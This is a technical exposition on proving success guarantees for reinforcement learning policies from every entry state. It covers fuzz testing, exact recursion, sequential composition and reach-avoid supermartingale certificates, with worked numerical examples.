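In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared random testing with five methods that generate difficult start states. They chose agents that rarely failed from random starts: 1.1% of the time for a car climbing out of a valley, 1.6% for a walking robot and 7.2% for a self-driving car in city traffic. Random testing did better than many of the methods on simple tasks, but guided search mattered more on complex ones.

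The valley car's movement has no randomness, so if its policy has none either, its average of 0.989 comes with an infimum of 0.

Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start. This avoids counting impossible tasks as failures, although it also excludes starts that are possible but too hard for both policies. The check makes no difference to whether an every-state guarantee holds, because an impossible entry state also violates the guarantee. But it does help the designer choose a repair. If another policy succeeds from the state, the designer can retrain the agent, and if none does, it may be better to remove the state from the entry set.

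#### What a search does to the average

Searching for the boundary between success and failure changes the distribution of start states, so the success rate in the search is a poor guide to ordinary use. Kim tested a robot arm's pick-and-place controller in 10,000 conditions spread evenly over eight parameters, such as friction and object mass, and it succeeded in 33.3%. To find the boundary, Kim then ran 10,000 more tests in the region where success rates had been between 30% and 70%, and the controller succeeded in 63.9%. The combined rate of 48.6% depends on how many tests went into each stage, so it doesn't estimate the success rate for any particular use. A tester should keep the two sets of results apart and use the second to decide where to split or shrink the entry set.

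#### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no bad state doesn't establish a lower bound on σ(s) without a further assumption. The grid argument applies if σ(s) has a known Lipschitz constant and the search covered the entry set densely enough, and the share bound applies if the search drew its states independently from a known distribution. An adaptive search usually satisfies neither condition, because it chooses each state in response to earlier results and may ignore a region after a few successful runs. HooVer's 800,000 runs could all miss a bad region that makes up a ten-millionth of the entry set.

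The tester can reserve part of the budget for independent random starts and analyse those runs separately. If outcomes are deterministic and 300 such runs all succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that failing states make up at most 1% of the start distribution. The search may have made a remaining bad region less plausible, but it doesn't lower the 1% bound.

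## Proofs that cover every entry state

A proof can rule out bad entry states that a search might miss. It works from a model of the environment instead of observed runs, so it requires the transition probabilities, or the equations of motion and the distribution of any random disturbance.

### Exact calculation in finite models

With finitely many states, known transition probabilities and a fixed policy, a short program can calculate σ(s) exactly for every state. Let u_k(s) be the probability that the policy reaches the exit set from s within k steps. For an exit state, u_k(s) is always 1. For any other state,

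- u_0(s) = 0, because no steps remain;
- u_{k+1}(s) is the sum of P_π(s, s′) × u_k(s′) over all next states s′, where P_π(s, s′) is the probability that the policy's next action leads from s to s′.

After T_c rounds, the result is σ_c(s). States in which the task has already failed, such as lava, keep the value 0.

Suppose a robot is one, two or three cells from an exit. At each step, it moves one cell forward with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is.

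| Steps left | 1 cell away | 2 cells away | 3 cells away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.9963 | 0.9477 |

With a limit of four steps, the average over the three positions is 0.981, but the infimum is 0.9477, so the policy just misses an every-state guarantee of 0.95.

The grid labyrinth of Neary and colleagues has 1,600 states. If the agent has three actions, each state has at most three possible next states, because a slip only replaces one action's effect with another's. For a limit of 100 steps, the calculation takes about 480,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Testing all 1,600 states would take about 325,000 runs to support a bound of 0.95, even if every run succeeded.

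So although the infimum is hard to find in general, Neary and colleagues could have calculated it for the grid. If the program chooses the best action at every step instead of the policy's action, the same recursion gives the highest achievable success probability from each state. This would have shown whether another policy could have exceeded the 0.88 that the training run reached in the upper lava room.

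The ball labyrinth has infinitely many states. A designer could divide its positions and velocities into cells and treat each cell as one state, but this introduces an error at every step. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) point out that these errors accumulate, so longer runs need more cells. They instead look for a function that proves a bound without calculating σ(s).

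### Sequential composition

This approach has roots in robot control. In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999) chained controllers for a robot that bats a ball with a paddle. Each controller has a goal and a domain, the set of states from which it reaches that goal. One controller can hand over to a second if the first controller's goal lies inside the second's domain.

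The designer builds the chain backward. The last controller's goal is the goal of the whole task, the one before it has a goal inside the last one's domain, and so on until the domains cover the states where the robot may start. During a run, the robot checks which domains contain the current state and uses the matching controller nearest the end of the chain. If something knocks the ball off course, the robot can return to an earlier controller.

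A controller's goal corresponds to a subtask's exit set and its domain to the entry set, so the handover rule is Neary and colleagues' composability condition. But they fix the entry set first and then train a policy for it, whereas here the region of guaranteed success determines the entry set. If every controller is certain to succeed from its domain, the chain is also certain to succeed, because every probability in the product is 1.

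A common way to prove that a controller reaches its goal is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the system reaches the goal. If all obstacles have higher values than the starting state, the system can never hit one. Random disturbances break this argument because they can raise the number.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Žikelić and colleagues therefore require the number to fall only in expectation. They call their function V a reach-avoid supermartingale. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value.) For a required success probability p below 1, V must be continuous and satisfy four conditions:

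1. **Nonnegativity.** V(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. **Initial condition.** V(s) ≤ 1 in every entry state.
3. **Safety.** V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. **Expected decrease.** There is a number ε > 0 such that, in every state outside the exit set with V(s) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(s) − ε.

The threshold in conditions 3 and 4 is 10 for p = 0.90, 20 for p = 0.95 and 100 for p = 0.99. When p = 0.95, a run can reach an unsafe state only if V rises from at most 1 to at least 20, although V tends to fall at every step.

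These conditions imply that, from every entry state, the policy has probability at least p of reaching the exit set without first entering an unsafe state. Let M = 1/(1 − p), and let a run start at an entry state s and stop when it reaches the exit set or a state with V ≥ M.

1. Before the run stops, the expected value of V falls by at least ε per step. It starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε. The run therefore stops with probability 1.
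2. Let b be the probability that it stops in a state with V ≥ M. V is never negative, so its expected value at the end is at least b × M. But this expected value can't be higher than V(s), which is at most 1. So b ≤ 1/M = 1 − p.
3. With probability at least p, the run therefore reaches the exit set before V reaches M. It hasn't touched an unsafe state, because V is at least M in all of them.

This proof uses the entry state only through the condition V(s) ≤ 1. If V exceeded 1 in some entry states but its mean over some start distribution were at most 1, the same argument would give only an average guarantee for that distribution. For each entry state s, the argument gives a success probability of at least 1 − (1 − p) × V(s).

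#### An example on a line

Suppose a robot moves along a line with the exit at position 0 and lava at position 8. It may start at position 1, 2 or 3. Each step takes it one position towards the exit with probability 0.8 or towards the lava with probability 0.2.

Let V(x) = 2^(x−3). Its values at the three entry positions are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and its value at the lava is 32. The expected next value is 0.8 × V(x)/2 + 0.2 × 2V(x) = 0.8V(x), so V falls by 20% on average, a drop of at least 0.05. All four conditions hold for p = 0.95. Since the value at the lava is 32, more than the 20 needed for p = 0.95, V proves a success probability of at least 1 − 1/32, or about 0.969, from every entry position.

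The true success probability from position 3, the worst entry state, is about 0.999. The certificate is valid, but its bound on the failure probability is more than thirty times too high. With 3^(x−3) instead, the value at the lava is 243, and the proven success probability for the same policy rises to 0.996.

### Learning and checking a certificate

In the example, we could guess V. For larger systems, Žikelić and colleagues train a neural network to find it, usually together with the policy:

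1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for states in the exit set and a penalty for unsafe states.
2. Place a grid of points over the whole state space.
3. Train the network for V with a penalty at each grid point where it violates a condition. The last layer can't output negative numbers, so condition 1 always holds.
4. Check the remaining conditions for every state, including those between grid points.
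5. If the check finds violations, add those points to the training set, retrain both networks, make the grid finer and check again.

The loop ends with a proof or runs out of time. To verify a policy without changing it, the designer trains only the network for V.

The check has to cover the infinitely many states between grid points. For conditions 2 and 3, it uses interval arithmetic, which passes ranges of numbers through a network's layers and produces a range that is guaranteed to contain every output. The checker can therefore bound V over a whole grid cell at once.

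Condition 4 is harder because it involves the next state. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be Lipschitz constants for V, the policy and the dynamics. If a state is at most a distance τ from a grid point, V differs between them by at most τL_V, and the expected next value differs by at most τL_V L_f(L_π + 1). The checker therefore requires V to fall by more than τK at each grid point, where

K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1).

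This margin is large enough to guarantee that V also falls at every state in between.

A grid of test runs needs a Lipschitz constant for σ(s), which the runs can't supply. Here, a program can compute L_V and L_π from the network weights, and the designer supplies L_f from the known dynamics. To bound the expected next value without sampling, the checker divides the possible disturbances into intervals, bounds V over each one, and weights these bounds by the intervals' probabilities.

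The grid can still be very large. Suppose L_V = 5, the other two constants are 1, and V falls by 0.05 at each grid point. Then K = 15, and every state must be within about 0.0033 of a grid point, where distance is the sum of the differences in all coordinates. For two coordinates with a range of 3 each, this takes about 810,000 points. For four such coordinates, the number the ball has, it takes about 10 trillion. The training therefore also penalizes large Lipschitz constants, since smoother networks allow a coarser grid.

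#### What the method proved

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a linear system with two state variables, and a task where an agent must avoid two obstacles. They added random disturbances and allowed three hours for each attempt. The table gives the highest success probability that each version proved for every initial state.

| Version | 2D system | Pendulum | Obstacles |
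|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier certificate, extended | 0.834 | 0.479 | failed |
| New method, long pre-training | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Short pre-training, policy then fixed | failed | failed | failed |
| Short pre-training, policy still trainable | 0.967 | failed | 0.809 |

The extended version in the first row looked for a proof that the system reaches its target, then worked out what that proof implied about unsafe states. Considering the target and the unsafe states together gave much better bounds, especially for the pendulum.

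The last two rows come from an experiment in repairing poor policies, which were trained for 20 iterations of reinforcement learning instead of 100. The method couldn't verify any of these policies as they were, but it proved a bound for two of the three tasks when it could also change the policy. The changes may have made the policies more successful, or they may only have made them smoother and therefore easier to check.

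For the 2D system, the bound was even higher after short pre-training than after long pre-training. So these numbers partly measure how well the search for a certificate went.

A designer could use 0.933 as p_c without any test runs, provided the subtask has no time limit. But five subtasks with this bound would guarantee an overall success probability of only 0.707. To guarantee 0.95 overall, each subtask would need a bound of about 0.99, which raises the threshold for V from about 15 to 100.

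### Certificates for a chain of subtasks

The 2023 method of Žikelić and colleagues combines these certificates with a task graph like the one DiRL uses. The start region has a proven probability of 1. The method then works forward through the graph, taking each region only after all the regions that lead to it:

1. Find the incoming subtasks whose starting regions have a proven probability at least as high as the overall requirement.
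2. For each one, train a policy and a certificate, and use a binary search to find the highest success probability that the method can prove.
3. Multiply this by the proven probability of reaching the subtask's starting region.
4. Keep the highest product as the proven probability for the new region.

Each target region becomes the initial set for the next subtask, so that subtask's certificate must satisfy V(s) ≤ 1 throughout the region. A bound that holds throughout the region justifies multiplying the two probabilities, as in the theorem of Neary and colleagues.

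The experiment used the nine-room building described earlier, a square of side 3. The agent had to get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. The regions were squares of side 0.2 in the middle of the rooms.

Žikelić and colleagues first tried to verify the whole task as one subtask, but they couldn't prove any bound. With the task split up, the method found a route of three subtasks with bounds of 0.723, 0.615 and 0.745. Their product is 0.331, in line with the reported guarantee of 0.330. Another natural route, through the bottom right room, failed because the method couldn't verify all its subtasks within the limit of four hours each.

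Splitting the task therefore gave a weak guarantee where the proof for the undivided task had failed. It may also have improved the policies, because the policy for the undivided task sometimes hit walls in the plotted runs.

#### A tighter bound from the same certificate

The 2023 paper also proves a higher success probability from the same kind of function. It replaces the fixed decrease ε with a percentage decrease, so the expected next value is at most γV(s) for some γ below 1. Any function that satisfies the original conditions also satisfies this one. If V never exceeds the threshold λ where condition 4 applies, a decrease of at least ε is at least a fraction ε/λ of V(s), so γ = 1 − ε/λ works.

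The improvement comes from the time it takes to fail. If the agent moves at most a distance Δ per step, V can rise by at most L_V × Δ per step. A run that starts with V ≤ 1 therefore needs at least N steps to reach the threshold λ, where N is (λ − 1)/(L_V × Δ), rounded down. Over those steps, the percentage decreases reduce the bound on the failure probability from 1/λ to

γ^N / λ.

This follows from dividing V after t steps by γᵗ. The expected value of the quotient starts at 1 or less and never rises. In a run that fails, the quotient reaches at least λ/γ^N, so the probability of failure is at most γ^N/λ.

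For the nine rooms, Žikelić and colleagues illustrate the bound with γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1. With a threshold of 100, the proven success probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9986. With a threshold of 3, close to what the experiment achieved, the bound is much weaker, but it rises only from 0.667 to 0.680 because N is only 4.

#### Adding a time limit

A supermartingale proves that the agent eventually reaches the exit set, but Neary and colleagues count a subtask as a failure if it runs out of time. The percentage decrease in V also lets us account for a time limit. Suppose V is at least δ everywhere outside the exit set. After T steps, the runs that are still going contribute at most γᵀ to the expected value of V. Since V is at least δ on each of these runs, the probability of still running is at most γᵀ/δ.

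For the robot on the line, γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.25, so after 30 steps this probability is at most 0.005. The proven success probability within 30 steps is therefore 0.969 − 0.005 = 0.964. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound would take about 920 steps to fall to 0.01. A designer who wants a short time limit should therefore look for a certificate that falls quickly.

### What a proof assumes and what a failed proof means

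These proofs apply to a known model. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the designer knows the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances, and that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous. Collisions can violate the continuity assumption, just as they can make σ(s) jump.

Small errors in the model can also add up. If the model's distribution of next states is within total variation distance η of the real one in every state, the true probability of success within T steps can be as much as Tη lower than the proven one. With η = 0.001 and T = 100, a proven probability of 0.95 guarantees only 0.85 on the real robot. An every-state guarantee for the model is therefore weaker for the real system, and someone still has to test the model against reality.

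Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, criticizes another assumption, that the system stays inside a closed and bounded set whatever the disturbance. Many systems have no such set. For example, normally distributed noise can occasionally push a robot any distance.

These proofs are also hard to scale. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) says that time-invariant supermartingales need large neural networks, but the methods for checking networks work only for simple architectures. It proposes time-varying certificates that don't require checking a neural network.

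If the method runs out of time, the policy may be at fault, but the network for V may also be too small, the grid may be too coarse, or the training may have been unlucky. Žikelić and colleagues say that their algorithm may fail to return a policy and that its bounds need not be tight. The counterexamples in the training loop don't show that the policy is at fault, because they are states where V violates a condition, and the policy may succeed from all of them.

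A tester can learn more by running the policy repeatedly from the entry states where V is highest. If the policy often fails there, it needs more training. If it nearly always succeeds, a better certificate may be enough, although the runs can't replace the missing proof.

### Does a certificate exist whenever the guarantee is true?

If a true guarantee could lack a certificate of the required form, more computing time would never help. Xue investigates this for functions that bound the success probability directly. Such a function v must satisfy these conditions:

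- v(s) ≥ p in every initial state;
- v(s) is at most its expected value after the next step, in every safe state outside the target;
- v(s) ≤ 1 in the target, and v(s) ≤ 0 in unsafe states.

After any number of steps, v at the initial state is at most the probability of having reached the target plus a contribution from runs that are still going. If every run eventually reaches the target or leaves the safe set, and v is bounded in the safe set, that contribution shrinks to zero, so v is a lower bound on the success probability.

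The assumption that runs end is necessary. If a robot stands still in the middle of a room forever, v = 1 at that state satisfies the second condition, even though the robot never reaches its target.

Under this assumption, Xue proves that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so a certificate of this form exists exactly when the every-state guarantee is true. If the success probability is at least p from every initial state, it can itself serve as v. It equals its own expected value after the next step, for the same reason that the recursion for finite models works.

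#### Systems that may run forever

Xue also gives a version for systems that may stay in the safe set forever without reaching the target. It requires v(s) to be at most γ times its expected next value, for some γ below 1. This discount removes the contribution of endless runs. For a single initial state, such a function exists whenever the true success probability is strictly higher than p, because the loss from discounting shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

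With infinitely many entry states, there may be no single γ that works for all of them. Suppose the agent always succeeds but needs n steps from the n-th entry state. The discounted bound for that state is γⁿ. With γ = 0.999, the bound falls below 0.95 once n exceeds 51, and it eventually falls below 0.95 for any other γ below 1. So no discounted certificate proves even a 0.95 success probability for the whole set, although the true probability is 1 from every state.

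A single time limit for all entry states removes this difficulty. If the agent succeeds within T steps with probability at least p′ from every entry state, the discounted bound is at least γᵀ × p′ for all of them. When p′ is higher than p, the designer can choose γ so that γᵀ × p′ is at least p. For example, γ = 0.9999 is enough for T = 100, p′ = 0.96 and p = 0.95.

*Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves that, under additional assumptions, the discounted conditions are also necessary for a uniform guarantee over a closed and bounded set of initial states. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) addresses the corresponding problem in continuous time.

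A certificate can be hard to find even when it is known to exist. The proof of existence uses the true success probability, which is what the designer is trying to bound. This probability may also jump between neighbouring states, but the neural networks in the training loop can represent only continuous functions. Xue leaves efficient numerical methods for future work.

### When a proof covers only part of the entry set

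If a proof fails only the initial condition, because V is above 1 in one corner of the entry set, it remains valid wherever V is at most 1 and still gives a weaker bound in the corner. With p = 0.95 and a maximum V of 3, the success probability in the corner is at least 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85. The designer can keep the whole entry set with p_c = 0.85, or remove the corner and use 0.95.

A violation of the expected-decrease condition is more serious, even far from the entry set, because a run from any entry state might pass through that point. The designer can treat the surrounding area as unsafe and look for a function that is at least 20 there. But if the policy often passes through the area, no such function will exist.

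#### The effect on earlier subtasks

If the designer removes the corner from the entry set, composability requires removing it from the exit sets of earlier subtasks too. An earlier subtask's guarantee then no longer applies, because reaching the corner no longer counts as success. Its certificate is also incomplete, because the expected-decrease condition on V now applies in the corner, which was exempt as part of the exit set. The policy may also never have been trained in the corner, since training runs used to end on arrival there.

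The loss can be smaller than the share of arrivals in the corner, because a robot that used to stop at the edge of a doorway can now keep moving and may reach the centre before its time runs out. The designer needs a new proof for the earlier subtask to find out how often this happens.

If that proof also covers only part of its entry set, the subtask before it needs a smaller exit set. This can repeat back to the first subtask. If the task's initial state falls outside the proven part of the first entry set, the chain has no guarantee at that value of p.

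Other subtasks that start in the same region keep their guarantees, because a bound that holds for every state in a set also holds for every state in any subset. If they don't need the smaller region, the designer can keep the old version of the earlier subtask for them and train a second version that ends only in the smaller region.

#### Working backward from the goal

To avoid this repeated work, the designer can train the subtasks in order from last to first, as in sequential composition. After training the last subtask, the designer finds the region from which it provably succeeds with the required probability, and uses that region as the exit set when training the subtask before it. The designer then repeats this for each earlier subtask, so that each policy trains for an exit set its successor can already handle.

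Unlike DiRL's averages, a proof that covers every entry state doesn't depend on the policies for earlier subtasks, so the designer can complete it before those policies exist. The 2023 method of Žikelić and colleagues works forward like DiRL, but it fixes all the regions in advance, so each proof must cover a whole region.

The backward order works best when each subtask has one successor. In a library, a subtask's exit set must lie inside the proven region of every subtask that may follow it. If the proven regions of a left turn and a right turn don't overlap, the designer needs a separate version of the earlier subtask for each turn.
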